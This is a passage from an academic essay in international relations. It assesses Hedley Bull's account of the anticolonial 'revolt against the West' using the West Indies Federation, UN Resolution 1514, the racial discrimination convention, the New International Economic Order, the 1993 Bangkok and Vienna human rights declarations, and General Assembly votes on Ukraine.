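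The principle behind this was nondomination, a term she borrows from republican political theory. Republicans argue that a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. The same can be true of a country. Suppose a new state sells nearly all its cocoa to companies from one rich country and borrows from that country's banks. Its government may drop a plan to tax the companies even though no one has threatened it. No foreign power has intervened, and the state is legally sovereign. Nkrumah called this condition neocolonialism.

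Some of the group had learned the limits of sovereignty from Ethiopia. Nkrumah was passing through London in 1935, on his way to study in the United States, when he heard the news of the invasion. He later wrote that he felt as if the whole city had declared war on him personally. Padmore and the Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James founded a society there to support the Ethiopians. They had watched a sovereign African state with a seat in the League of Nations lose its independence, so it is not surprising that they wanted more than formal sovereignty.

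Caribbean thinkers had a further reason, since talk of "re-admission" to the society of states makes sense for China or Persia but not for Trinidad. Williams and Michael Manley, later prime minister of Jamaica, pointed out that Europeans had destroyed the islands' earlier societies and built new ones around plantations worked by enslaved Africans and indentured labourers from India and China. There was no earlier state to restore, and almost all of the economy depended on foreign trade.

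Getachew describes three worldmaking projects. Anticolonial leaders turned self-determination into a legal right at the United Nations, tried to unite new states in regional federations, and demanded the New International Economic Order. The legal right was meant to stop stronger states from interfering, and the federations were meant to make new states less dependent on them. The federations are the hardest of the three projects to fit into Bull's account, in which the peoples in revolt adopted the European state more or less as they found it.

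### The West Indies Federation

Ten British territories in the Caribbean formed the West Indies Federation in January 1958 and expected it to become independent as one country. Williams was its most ambitious advocate. He had written his Oxford dissertation on the economics of slavery and abolition, taught at Howard University in Washington, and then gone into politics at home. According to Getachew, he and Nkrumah took the United States as their model because it too was a federation of former colonies.

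They hoped a federation could do what a small state could not, which was to offer a larger and more varied home market, plan development for the whole region, move money from richer members to poorer ones, and organise a common defence. An island that exports sugar to Britain and imports most of what it needs can do very little when the price of sugar falls. In a federation that also had Trinidad's oil and Jamaica's bauxite, a bad year for sugar would matter less. A foreign company looking for a factory site would also deal with one government, instead of ten competing to offer it the lowest taxes.

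The federal government never had the powers to attempt this. It could not tax incomes for its first five years and depended largely on contributions from its members. Jamaica had more than half the federation's population but only 17 of the 45 seats in its lower house. In 1959 Williams's government published *The Economics of Nationhood*, which proposed a strong central government that could tax and plan across the region. Jamaica's premier, Norman Manley (Michael's father), supported the federation but wanted a central government that would leave Jamaica's taxes and industries alone. Many Jamaicans expected to pay for the smaller islands and get little back.

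Manley put Jamaica's membership of the federation to a referendum in September 1961, and about 54 per cent voted to leave. Williams remarked that one from ten leaves nought, and took Trinidad out as well. Britain dissolved the federation in May 1962, and Jamaica and Trinidad became independent separately that August. Getachew says that the federal projects gave way to functional integration, in which governments co-operated in particular fields, and that this strengthened the nation-state instead of replacing it.

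Bull's defenders have two good replies. First, a successful West Indies Federation would have been a state, with one seat at the United Nations, one set of embassies and one army, like the United States. Nobody thinks the union of the thirteen American colonies threatened the society of states. Federation would have changed the number of states in the Caribbean and how much they could do, but not what a state was.

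The other reply is that Jamaican voters, not a foreign power, ended the West Indies Federation. When people had to choose between a large state that could resist dependence and a small one they could control, many preferred the small one. African governments made a similar choice in 1963, when they set up an organisation of separate states instead of the union Nkrumah wanted. This supports Watson's recollection that Bull thought the new rulers accepted the state because it served their needs.

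Neither reply refutes Getachew's point about aims. Williams wanted a federation because he expected formal equality to leave Trinidad dependent, and "equal membership" is a poor description of that aim. The vote was also fairly close, and the federation Jamaicans rejected was a weak version of the one Williams proposed. Bull presents the peoples in revolt as capturing the state and using it, as though they had settled on the state from the beginning, when some of them were still arguing about that choice in 1962.

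Getachew acknowledges that leaders who feared foreign interference began to treat opposition at home as subversion. Cold War interventions in places such as the Congo and Vietnam made them more protective of their sovereignty, and by the late 1970s their internationalism had shrunk to what she calls "a minimalist defense of the state". Bull was therefore right when he wrote in 1984 that few things mattered more to Third World governments than sovereignty. But that priority was what remained after larger plans had failed, so it would be a mistake to infer their original aims from it.

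### Racial equality as a principle of order

Amitav Acharya gives a different reason to think the revolt aimed at more than membership. In *Race and racism in the founding of the modern world order* (2022), he calls Bull's idea of order "rather status quo-oriented" because it is about preserving the state system, keeping promises and protecting property. He argues that anticolonial leaders had their own conception of world order, and that racial equality was central to it.

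His argument depends on separating racial equality from sovereign equality. States are sovereign equals if none has legal authority over another. Racial equality concerns how people are treated inside states as well as how states treat each other. Japan was already a sovereign state and a great power in 1919, so it must have wanted something else when it asked for a racial equality clause. Acharya says Japan wanted to protect its own nationals from discrimination and to rank with the Western powers, not to help other Asians or black people.

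The founders of the United Nations adopted the principle of equality between states but not that of equality between races. Article 2 of the Charter affirms the sovereign equality of members, while race appears only in lists of grounds on which governments should not discriminate in respecting human rights. Acharya searched the records of the San Francisco conference of 1945 and found that nobody used the words "racism" or "racialism" in the general discussions. Haiti's delegation asked unsuccessfully for racial and religious non-discrimination to be placed alongside the equality of states. In his closing speech Jan Smuts, the prime minister of segregated South Africa, praised Britain as "the greatest colonial world power".

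Three years later, two Indian delegates won a small change to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the addition of the word "colour". The draft forbade discrimination by race, and Minoo Masani pointed out that race and colour were not necessarily the same thing. Other delegates said the word was unnecessary because the Charter had not included it. Hansa Mehta replied that the Declaration should go further than the Charter. The amendment passed by ten votes to none, with six abstentions.

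Acharya explains the silence of 1945 partly by who was absent. He mistakenly says that only four of the countries represented at Bandung in 1955 had been at San Francisco (Egypt, India, Liberia and Turkey). Ethiopia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Syria also attended both. His broader point is still reasonable, because the countries at both conferences were a minority of the fifty at San Francisco, and India's delegates represented a government that answered to London.

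He also suggests that an explicit principle of racial equality in the Charter would have made it harder for South Africa to defend itself by invoking the rule against intervention. Perhaps it would have, but such wording alone probably would not have led South Africa to end apartheid much sooner, since apartheid lasted more than 25 years after the General Assembly adopted its convention on racial discrimination in 1965.

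Bull would have agreed with much of this, since he too distinguished racial equality from equal sovereignty. But he would have resisted calling racial equality a kind of order. The great powers of 1900 were racist, but they limited violence among themselves and kept most of their agreements with each other. Bull could call their arrangements orderly and unjust, while someone who makes equality part of the meaning of "order" would have to describe them differently. Acharya defines world order more loosely, as the way the world is organised in a given period, so he and Bull partly mean different things by the word.

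Acharya's history is a bigger problem for Bull than his definitions are. In the reform reading, the rebels held Western governments to principles those governments already professed. That is true of sovereign equality but much less true of racial equality between peoples. Japan proposed racial equality in 1919 and Haiti did in 1945, but the leading Western governments kept it out of the Covenant and the Charter. Many people in the West had campaigned against slavery and racism, but their governments had not accepted racial equality as a rule of international society. Bull nevertheless counted the struggle for racial equality among those that appealed to Western values.

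### What Bull's successors kept

The 2017 volume also covers women and indigenous peoples, and none of Bull's five struggles is specifically about either group. Ann Towns writes about gender, and Neta Crawford writes about the making of international society from an indigenous perspective. The volume also includes a chapter by Audie Klotz on racial inequality and one by Ian Hall, "The 'Revolt Against the West' Revisited", which returns to the subject of the 1984 essay.

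Bull's omission of indigenous peoples matters for his argument. He called the state the "great instrument" of the revolt, but for many indigenous peoples the state is the opponent, even when it was once a colony. Paul Keal, in a chapter that Humphreys discusses, observes that indigenous sovereignty is a right claimed by a group, which fits awkwardly with Bull's view of world justice as a matter for individuals. Bull's category of justice for "nations" might be stretched to cover it, but he used that category mostly for peoples who wanted to become states. A Maori or Mapuche movement that wants authority over its land but not a seat at the United Nations is neither joining the society of states nor attacking it, so "reform or challenge" is the wrong question to ask about it.

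Dunne and Reus-Smit also replaced "expansion" with "globalization", to get away from the idea that Europeans made the rules and everyone else received them. Burles doubts that this goes far enough. Bull had said that world order was only the sum of regional orders until the later nineteenth century, so he had to explain how a new, global political system came about. The newer histories begin with worldwide interaction and use it to explain how the society of states developed. Burles objects that this treats what needed explaining as the explanation. A worldwide system of states starts to look permanent, and historians can then see only changes within it.

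If Burles is right, the revision makes the problem with Bull's question worse in one respect, because historians who take a worldwide system for granted will tend to see Williams's federation, or Nkrumah's, as a detour on the way to separate states. Bull and Watson at least thought the global society of states was recent and might not last.

Akami questions the term "West". Dunne and Reus-Smit treat culture as varied, even within one civilisation, but she finds that their contributors still write of "Western values" without defining them, and set them against threats from outside. They also accept that people in many regions held ideas of freedom and equality. She asks why anyone should still call those ideas Western, especially when opponents of the ideas can use the label to dismiss them as foreign. Bull had similar doubts, but he still asked whether cultural liberation was a revolt against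 "Western values as such". An Iranian who opposed the clerics in 1979 because she wanted equal rights for women could reasonably have objected to the question.

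## What Third World majorities did to the rules

It is hard to settle whether a value is Western, but there is a record of how Third World governments used their majority in the General Assembly. If the reform reading is right, they should have used their votes to extend existing rules to more people. If the challenge reading is right, we should find rules that states stopped obeying, or law that lawyers could no longer state with confidence. Scholars who think Bull's question is badly framed would expect the majority to have tried to change the purpose of the rules.

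### Resolution 1514

The UN Charter of 1945 left in place the old rule that a colonial power's title was valid whatever the inhabitants wanted, but under Article 73 governments with colonies took on a duty to develop self-government in them, according to each territory's circumstances and its people's stage of advancement. They accepted no deadline and largely judged the progress themselves.

A colonial government could therefore always reply that a colony was not ready. This was often partly true, and the government usually bore much of the responsibility. The Congo had fewer than thirty African university graduates when it became independent in June 1960, after Belgium had controlled its schools for more than fifty years.

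The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev brought the subject to the Assembly that September, asking it to demand immediate independence for every colony. Several Asian and African delegations welcomed this but preferred a draft of their own. *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a chapter of the United Nations' yearbook for 1960, reports that Tunisia's delegate said they did not want the issue to become another quarrel between East and West. Cambodia introduced the Asian and African draft, which eventually had 43 sponsors. Mellish shows that the sponsors took the draft's first paragraph, on "alien subjugation", from the Bandung communiqué.

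In this text, which became Resolution 1514, the Assembly declared that all peoples have the right of self-determination. It called for immediate steps to transfer power without conditions in the remaining colonies, and said that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

The rule about preparedness follows from the rule about peoples. Under Article 73, a government granted independence once a colony had qualified for it, so it made sense to ask about qualifications. If a people already has the right to independence, the colonial power is withholding something that belongs to them, and their level of education is irrelevant.

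Mellish considers this the end of the "standard of civilization" as a test for statehood. He says the resolution radically changed who could hold sovereignty but kept a conservative view of what it meant, because the new states wanted the old states' rights in their strongest form. He offers this as a reply to Bull, who he says feared that the new states would reject the norms of international society. The reply answers Bull's worries better than his considered view, since Bull himself observed how much the new states valued sovereignty.

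Mellish somewhat overstates how new the resolution was. He writes that the Charter barely mentions "peoples" before its chapter on colonies, but Article 1 already lists respect for the self-determination of peoples among the UN's purposes. The Assembly turned this purpose into a right and removed the conditions, roughly as the reform reading would predict.

The colonial powers mostly objected on practical grounds. Britain's delegate said that 29 British territories had fewer than a million people each, and 14 of those had fewer than 100,000. Australia cited the physical difficulties of eastern New Guinea. The American delegate said that some peoples, including Puerto Ricans, had freely chosen something other than independence. He had a point, because the sponsors emphasized complete independence, and a people choosing freely might choose something else. The Assembly addressed this the next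 day in Resolution 1541, which allowed a territory to associate or merge with an existing state instead of becoming independent.

On 14 December the Assembly voted 47 to 29, with 22 abstentions, to reject a Soviet amendment that would have required independence everywhere by the end of 1961. It then adopted the declaration by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. The abstainers, whom Edward Heath named in a written answer (UK Parliament, 1960), were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand had taken Britain's side in the debate, and the Netherlands still had colonies, but both voted in favour. According to Mellish, Britain and France had put considerable pressure on the United States to abstain.

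Mellish takes the lack of votes against as a sign that even the colonial powers could no longer justify colonial rule. But Portugal, which abstained, still called its African colonies provinces and fought wars in three of them until army officers overthrew its government in 1974. The resolution was only a recommendation, and support for it narrowed as the easier cases were settled. *The situation with regard to the implementation of the Declaration* (United Nations, 1963) records a follow-up vote of 95 to none with 6 abstentions, in which Australia voted in favour. *Implementation of the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries* (United Nations, 1973) records a vote of 104 to 5 with 19 abstentions. By then most of the large territories left were Portuguese or under white minority rule.

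Rhodesia shows what had changed in practice. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965. The country had ministries, courts, an army and a more developed economy than many UN members, so it would have passed a test of preparedness quite easily. But no state formally recognised it, because its government represented the whites, who were about 5 per cent of the population. Nauru, by contrast, became independent in 1968 with about 6,000 inhabitants.

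Robert Jackson argued in *Quasi-States* (1990) that this change gave many new governments a legal right to be left alone even though they could not police their own territory or provide basic services. They survived largely because other states recognised them. This is probably the best argument that Resolution 1514 weakened international society. The harm, though, fell mostly on people living under such governments and less on order among states, although a collapsing state can draw in its neighbours, as the Congo did in the 1990s.

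The sponsors also protected themselves with the resolution's sixth paragraph, in which the Assembly condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity or territorial integrity. Guatemala, which claimed British Honduras, wanted to add that self-determination could not impair a state's right to recover territory. It withdrew the amendment when Indonesia, which claimed western New Guinea, said the sixth paragraph already covered the point. Both governments apparently thought the paragraph helped their claim to a neighbouring colony, whatever its people wanted.

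Courts have since given the resolution more legal weight than its sponsors could have expected. In 2019 the International Court of Justice treated it as a statement of customary law when advising on the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Global Governance* summarises the court's finding that the islands "have not been properly decolonized". Governments have been less consistent. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed a plan by Morocco, one of the resolution's 43 sponsors in 1960, for autonomy in Western Sahara as a basis for settling the dispute. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Decolonisation That Never Was* (2025) describes this as a retreat from the right of self-determination.

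### The racial discrimination convention

The Charter barred the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, so how a government treated people within its borders was mostly its own business. India tested this rule in 1946 by complaining to the General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of its Indian population, and South Africa replied that the matter was domestic. African and Asian states wanted a treaty that would prevent governments from using this defence where race was concerned.

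The treaty on racial discrimination grew out of a UN sub-commission's proposal for action against antisemitism and other racial and religious prejudice, made after vandals painted swastikas on synagogues in Europe and elsewhere in the winter of 1959–60. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on the Elimination of All Racial Discrimination* (2012), the General Assembly asked for a declaration and a convention on racial discrimination in December 1962, and in November 1963 it adopted the declaration and asked for "absolute priority" for the convention. The Assembly dealt with religious intolerance separately and much more slowly. It adopted a declaration on it in 1981 and has never adopted a convention.

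In January 1964 the sub-commission had several drafts before it and chose to work from the one by Morris Abram, an American civil rights lawyer from Georgia. Mohamed Awad of Egypt made the motion, which passed by 7 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the meeting record reproduced in UN Watch's *UN endorses Morris Abram’s draft anti-racism convention*. Governments then changed and added to the text for nearly two years.

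The final convention requires states to end discrimination based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, and to punish incitement to racial hatred. It allows temporary special measures to help disadvantaged groups. States report to a committee of independent experts, which can also receive complaints from one state about another, and from individuals if their government has agreed to allow it. The convention was the first UN human rights treaty with such a committee.

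The voting record in the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of all Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) shows 106 votes in favour on 21 December 1965, none against, and an abstention by Mexico. Ten members, including South Africa, did not vote. Portugal voted in favour while fighting to keep its African colonies, so a favourable vote did not always mean much. The United States also voted in favour but did not ratify the convention until 1994. People's Archive of Rural India's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* puts the number of parties at 182.

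Steven Jensen, a historian at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, uses this episode to dispute the idea that Western states made human rights law and others later signed it. In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), he argues that the UN's human rights work had stalled by the early 1960s, partly because neither superpower wanted much scrutiny, and that newly independent states revived it by putting race first. Ghana and the Philippines pressed for the convention to include effective supervision of states' compliance. Jamaica, independent since August 1962, proposed an international year for human rights, which the UN held in 1968. Jensen thinks the convention also helped to unblock the two general human rights covenants, which the Assembly adopted in 1966, eighteen years after the Universal Declaration.

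In *Individual Rights and the Making of the International System* (2013), Reus-Smit makes a related argument about an earlier period. When work on the covenants began, Britain and other colonial powers wanted a clause that would let a government accept the covenants without applying them to its colonies. Their delegates said some colonial peoples were not advanced enough for all the rights, an argument much like the one about preparedness. Asian, Arab and Latin American delegates helped defeat the clause in 1950. Reus-Smit says several postcolonial states also defended civil and political rights and wanted strong means of enforcing them. In his view, they tied the claim to self-determination to individual rights, arguing that nobody could enjoy these rights under colonial rule.

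This evidence weakens the charge that the rebels had only borrowed Western values. Delegates who wanted stricter rules than Britain or the United States did were helping to decide what those values would mean in law, not simply flattering a Western audience. India's delegates had already done this in 1948, when they added "colour" to the Universal Declaration.

But the argument does not show that postcolonial governments were firmly committed to individual rights. Samuel Moyn, in *The Last Utopia* (2010), argues that anticolonialism was mainly a struggle for collective independence, not a human rights movement. Mellish's reading of Resolution 1514 gives him some support. The resolution's sponsors made self-determination the right on which the others depend, and looked to the state to protect the rest. A government that believes this can easily conclude that opponents of the state are enemies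 of rights.

The convention has limits that suited the states that drafted it. It does not cover distinctions a state makes between citizens and non-citizens, which mattered in countries with large immigrant minorities. No government brought a formal complaint against another under the convention until 2018, nearly fifty years after it came into force. The "conspiracy of silence" Bull described had weakened enough for states to accept a committee of experts, but they preferred to leave the criticism to the experts.

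Even so, governments could not control how others interpreted the rules they had written. India had proposed including the word "descent" in the definition of racial discrimination. In 1996 the committee told India that the word covered caste. India has disagreed ever since, but it now has to argue with the committee about something it could once have called a purely domestic matter.

### The New International Economic Order

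Poor countries' oldest grievance about economic rules concerned foreign property. After Mexico seized American-owned land, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the Mexican government in 1938 that a government taking foreign property owed "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. Western governments regarded this as international law, but Latin American governments, following Calvo, had never accepted it. Trade rules also worked poorly for countries that exported a few raw materials. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty, lowered tariffs by exchanging concessions, and a poor country had little to offer. In the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, a country's votes depended largely on how much it had paid in.

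The main demands of the New International Economic Order were:

- control over natural resources and the right to nationalise foreign companies;
- higher and steadier prices for raw materials, preferably linked to the price of imported manufactures;
- access to rich countries' markets without having to open one's own to the same extent;
- regulation of multinational companies and cheaper access to technology;
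- more aid, easier debts and a larger share of decisions at the IMF and the World Bank.

Poor countries had made most of these demands before with little effect, but the rise in the oil price gave them more force. Between October 1973 and January 1974 the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, raised the posted price of a barrel of Saudi crude from about $3 to $11.65. Algeria, an oil exporter, then asked for a special session of the General Assembly on raw materials and development. Higher oil prices badly hurt importers such as India and Tanzania, but most of them stood by OPEC. They hoped to raise the price of copper or bauxite in the same way, or at least to have OPEC's support in bargaining for the rest of the programme.

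The special session adopted a Declaration and a Programme of Action without a vote on 1 May 1974, although the United States and several of its allies immediately stated reservations. In December the same dispute came to a vote over the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which President Luis Echeverría of Mexico had proposed in 1972. The United Nations' *1648th meeting* (1974) records that the United States asked for a recorded vote on every amendment in committee, apparently so that nobody could later claim a consensus.

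The dispute was mainly about compensation. In a 1962 resolution on natural resources, the Assembly had said that a state taking foreign property should pay "appropriate compensation" in accordance with its own rules and with international law. The Charter, whose terms were very close to Calvo's doctrine, kept "appropriate compensation" but dropped the reference to international law. The state taking the property would consider its own laws and whatever circumstances it thought relevant, and its own courts would settle disputes unless the parties agreed otherwise.

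The Assembly adopted the Charter on 12 December 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions (United Nations, 1974). Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United States and West Germany voted against. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. The rich countries were divided about how to object, but those that provided most of the world's foreign investment had not agreed to the Charter.

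Third World governments had some doubts too. The United Nations' *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974) records statements several delegations made before the vote. Fiji supported the Charter's general principles but had not taken part in the committee's vote on the compensation clause. Its delegate wanted a reference to international law or a similar principle, and warned against curing one injustice in a way that allowed another. Bolivia and Paraguay objected to an article requiring neighbours to consult each other about shared resources such as rivers, because they thought it could restrict their sovereignty. China's delegate voted for the Charter but said it would still be "only a text on paper" once adopted.

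He was largely right about its legal effect. Libya had nationalised the interests of two American oil companies, which took the case to arbitration. The arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, ruled for the companies in 1977. To decide what the law was, he looked at how different groups of states had voted. He accepted the 1962 resolution as a statement of existing law because rich and poor countries had both supported it. He held that the Charter's article on compensation was a political declaration that the main industrial countries had rejected.

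This is one of the clearest tests of Bull's worry about soft law. The majority had adopted a text that conflicted with what Western governments considered the law, but an international lawyer could still explain which text counted and why. Libya refused to take part in the arbitration but later settled with the companies by supplying them with oil. It seems an exaggeration to say that the law had become mere opinion, though one award cannot show that it was unharmed, and for some years investors were unsure what they were owed.

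### An attack on liberal rules or a claim for a larger share

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, gives the strongest version of the view that the programme attacked existing economic rules. In *Structural Conflict* (1985), he distinguishes markets, in which buyers and sellers decide who gets what, from authoritative allocation, in which governments or international bodies decide. An agreement that fixes the price of cocoa is authoritative allocation. Krasner argues that the Third World wanted more of it in many areas, including shipping, foreign investment and deep-seabed mining.

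Krasner thinks these states wanted control as well as wealth. Copper made up more than 90 per cent of Zambia's exports, so a fall in the price could wreck the government's budget, and it had few other taxes to raise or reserves to spend. Such a government might well accept slightly lower income in return for less exposure to the market. Krasner adds that the demands continued while many developing countries were growing quickly, which would be strange if poverty were the only motive. He also distinguishes between trying to win more under existing rules and trying to change the rules, and thinks the Third World did both. Its governments could try to change the rules because sovereign equality gave them votes in the UN that they would never have had on the basis of their economies.

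Others see the programme as a claim for redistribution within the existing order. Getachew compares it to a welfare state on a world scale. A 1982 article by the political scientist John Ruggie lends support to this interpretation, though it is mostly about the rich countries. Ruggie used the term "embedded liberalism" for the economic settlement after 1945, in which governments opened their markets to each other but kept the means to protect their own societies from those markets. From January 1974, for example, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones. The European Community also supported the price of butter, and Third World governments could reasonably say that they wanted similar support for cocoa.

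Krasner is right that many of the demands aimed to replace market prices with political decisions across much of world trade, not just to add a few exceptions. But he overstates how liberal the existing rules were, and rules that favour markets differ from rules that let states coexist. States can maintain embassies, make treaties and limit violence while also using butter quotas and commodity agreements.

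Compensation is the difficult case, because it concerns promises and secure possession, which Bull counted among the elementary goals of order. If a government can seize a mine and then decide alone what it owes, the owner's possession is not very secure. But the Charter also listed the fulfilment of international obligations in good faith among its principles, and it did not claim that a state could take property for nothing. It proposed a weaker rule on compensation, which went further than equal treatment under the old rule but stopped short of abolishing it.

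The poor countries did gain some lasting changes. During the 1970s Kuwait, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and others took control of their oil industries, usually with negotiated compensation. In 1979 members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade adopted a permanent rule, the Enabling Clause, that lets rich countries charge poorer ones lower tariffs without asking for the same in return. This put a version of Bull's proportionate justice into trade law, though the rich countries decide how much preference to give.

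Third World governments lost on most of their other demands. The UN trade conference's staff had proposed a Common Fund of $6 billion to steady commodity prices. The fund that governments agreed to in 1980 was about an eighth of that size and did not begin operating until 1989. At a summit in Cancún in 1981, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher refused to let a UN body with equal votes take over decisions from the IMF and the World Bank. American interest rates had meanwhile risen sharply, which made debts much more expensive. In August 1982 Mexico, whose previous president had proposed the Charter ten years earlier, announced that it could not pay its creditors. Many Third World governments were soon negotiating separately with the IMF for loans with conditions about opening their economies.

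During the 1980s and 1990s, developing countries also signed hundreds of investment treaties. Many had compensation clauses close to Hull's rule and let foreign companies sue governments before international tribunals. In 1998 the law professor Andrew Guzman attributed this to competition. Poor countries as a group gained by resisting Hull's rule, he argued, but each could draw investors away from the others by accepting it. Their votes gave them no way to stop each other from doing so.

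### The UN tax convention

A current campaign resembles the one of the 1970s but is narrower. If a California company sells streaming subscriptions in Kenya but has no office there, Kenya cannot tax the profit on those sales under most tax treaties. The rule comes from principles that League of Nations experts developed in the 1920s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has led the revision of those principles since. The OECD has included more than a hundred other countries in its talks since 2016, but many African governments say they joined after others had settled the agenda.

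These governments want to negotiate tax rules at the United Nations, where each has a vote. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee approved their proposal for a framework convention by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions. Britain, the United States and the European Union's members, among others, voted against it. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted terms of reference for the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The EU's members abstained this time, leaving Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States against.

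The terms of reference call for a convention and two protocols, one of them on taxing services that companies sell across borders. The United States walked out of the first organisational meeting in February 2025 and invited others to follow, but none did. The negotiating committee began substantive work that August, was still negotiating in 2026, and is due to send its texts to the Assembly in 2027.

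The demand is for redistribution through a treaty, the most conventional instrument states have, and it fits the reform reading better than the Charter of 1974 did. A treaty also avoids the Charter's main weakness because it binds the governments that ratify it, but it will not bind those that stay out. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD's talks agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States from the main rules of their global minimum tax. If the United States can obtain that from a group it has stayed in, a UN majority will find it hard to tax American companies under a convention Washington has refused to negotiate.

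## Whether cultural difference has broken the shared rules

Governments can negotiate over tax or compensation without sharing a culture, provided they agree on what a treaty is and why anyone should keep one. Bull feared that peoples who returned to their own traditions might stop sharing even that understanding with the West. The four decades since then have provided evidence that he did not have.

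### Two hypotheses from Martin Wight

Buzan (2010), in *Culture and international society*, starts from Martin Wight's remark that a system of states will not come into being without "a degree of cultural unity". He draws two hypotheses from it, that states must share a culture before they can form a society and that a society of states becomes unstable once it expands beyond the culture it began in.

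Buzan cites evidence that rulers from very different cultures built up common rules just by dealing with each other, which should never have happened if the first hypothesis is true. The legal historian C. H. Alexandrowicz studied the dealings of European and Asian rulers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century and found that they met as equals under a law of nations adapted to local custom. When Hugo Grotius argued that the high seas should be open to everyone, his main precedent was practice in the Indian Ocean.

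A defender of Wight could answer that these contacts were too thin to count as a society. The point is hard to settle because, as Alan James complained, Wight used "common culture" very loosely. He might have meant a deep inheritance of religion and moral tradition, or only some agreed rules. If he meant only agreed rules, the hypothesis is that states need common rules to have common rules, which is true but empty. The hypothesis is worth testing only if culture means the deeper inheritance.

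The instability hypothesis predicts that states from other cultures should now be obeying the rules less as they become more numerous and more powerful, and that the states furthest from Europe in culture should be the first to stop.

Buzan offers a rival explanation, drawn from the economic historian Douglass North and his colleagues. In what they call a "natural state", a ruling coalition keeps the peace among its members by sharing out privileges, such as monopolies, and limits who may set up a company or a party. In an "open access order", almost anyone may do so. Both kinds of government can accept sovereignty and non-intervention. But democracy and individual rights directly threaten a natural state, because an independent newspaper or party could expose or take away the privileges that hold the coalition together. Buzan therefore expects the rulers of natural states to accept sovereignty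 and resist human rights whatever their culture, and to use culture as an argument when it helps them.

Japan and South Korea should be closer to China than to France on these questions if culture is the problem, but closer to France if the kind of government matters more.

### The human rights dispute of 1993

In spring 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to agree on a position for the United Nations world conference on human rights, held in Vienna that June. Leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore were then arguing that Asian societies put family and social order ahead of individual liberty. The Independent reported that 49 countries attended the Bangkok meeting, including Iraq, Syria, China and Burma, and that the Thai prime minister said there that changes in human rights practice must come "primarily from within".

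In the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration, Asian governments reaffirmed their commitment to the principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the delegates at Bandung had only "taken note" of in 1955. They said that human rights were universal and that no violation of them could be justified. They also wanted more developing countries represented in the UN's Centre for Human Rights, which suggests that they accepted its purpose.

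Their objections were mostly about who may judge and enforce. The Vienna conference, where 171 states were represented, adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) by consensus. The declaration settled several of these points differently.

| Issue | Bangkok, April 1993 | Vienna, June 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criticism | Stresses non-interference and opposes using human rights for political pressure | Calls human rights a legitimate concern of the international community |
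| Aid | Discourages making aid depend on human rights | Wants rights promoted "without conditions attached" |
| Development | A universal right, with the main obstacles in the world economy | A universal right, but lack of development does not excuse abuses |
| Self-determination | For peoples under colonial or alien rule or foreign occupation | For all peoples, without breaking up states whose governments represent everyone |

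Both texts address culture in nearly the same words. According to the Bangkok text, human rights are universal, but governments must consider them with national and regional particularities in mind. According to the Vienna text, governments must bear those particularities in mind, but have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. The drafters in Vienna kept the phrase the Asian governments wanted and moved it into the subordinate clause. They also said that violence against women arising from "cultural prejudice" was incompatible with human dignity, so culture could not excuse it.

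The Asian governments gained something too, because in Vienna the United States accepted that the right to development existed. It had cast the only vote against the UN's declaration on that right in 1986. The phrase about conditions was ambiguous enough to suit everyone, since donors could take it to mean that governments must respect rights unconditionally and recipients could read it as a call for donors to stop attaching conditions to aid.

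Wong (1993), in *Human rights*, fairly called the Bangkok Declaration a catalogue of "qualifications and escape clauses". A government that wants to jail a journalist can find a paragraph in it to justify doing so. But governments write escape clauses into rules they expect to be held to. If the signatories had rejected human rights as a Western doctrine, they could have said so in Bangkok, where no Western government was negotiating the text.

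The list of participants also fits Buzan's explanation better than the cultural one. Baathist Iraq, Buddhist Burma and communist China shared almost no religious or moral tradition, but each had reasons to fear foreign scrutiny of its prisons. Asian human rights organisations from the same cultures as the governments had met in Bangkok a few days earlier and taken the opposite position, declaring that promoting human rights did not encroach on national sovereignty.

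### The votes on Ukraine

Bull always expected disagreement over human rights. Sovereign equality and territorial integrity are more fundamental to international society, and the UN General Assembly has voted on them repeatedly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

| Date | Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Russian withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
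| 12 October 2022 | Rejecting Russia's annexations | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| 23 February 2023 | Withdrawal and a just peace | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Ukraine's text | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| 24 February 2025 | American text, as amended | 93 | 8 | 73 |
| 24 February 2026 | Ceasefire and lasting peace | 107 | 12 | 51 |

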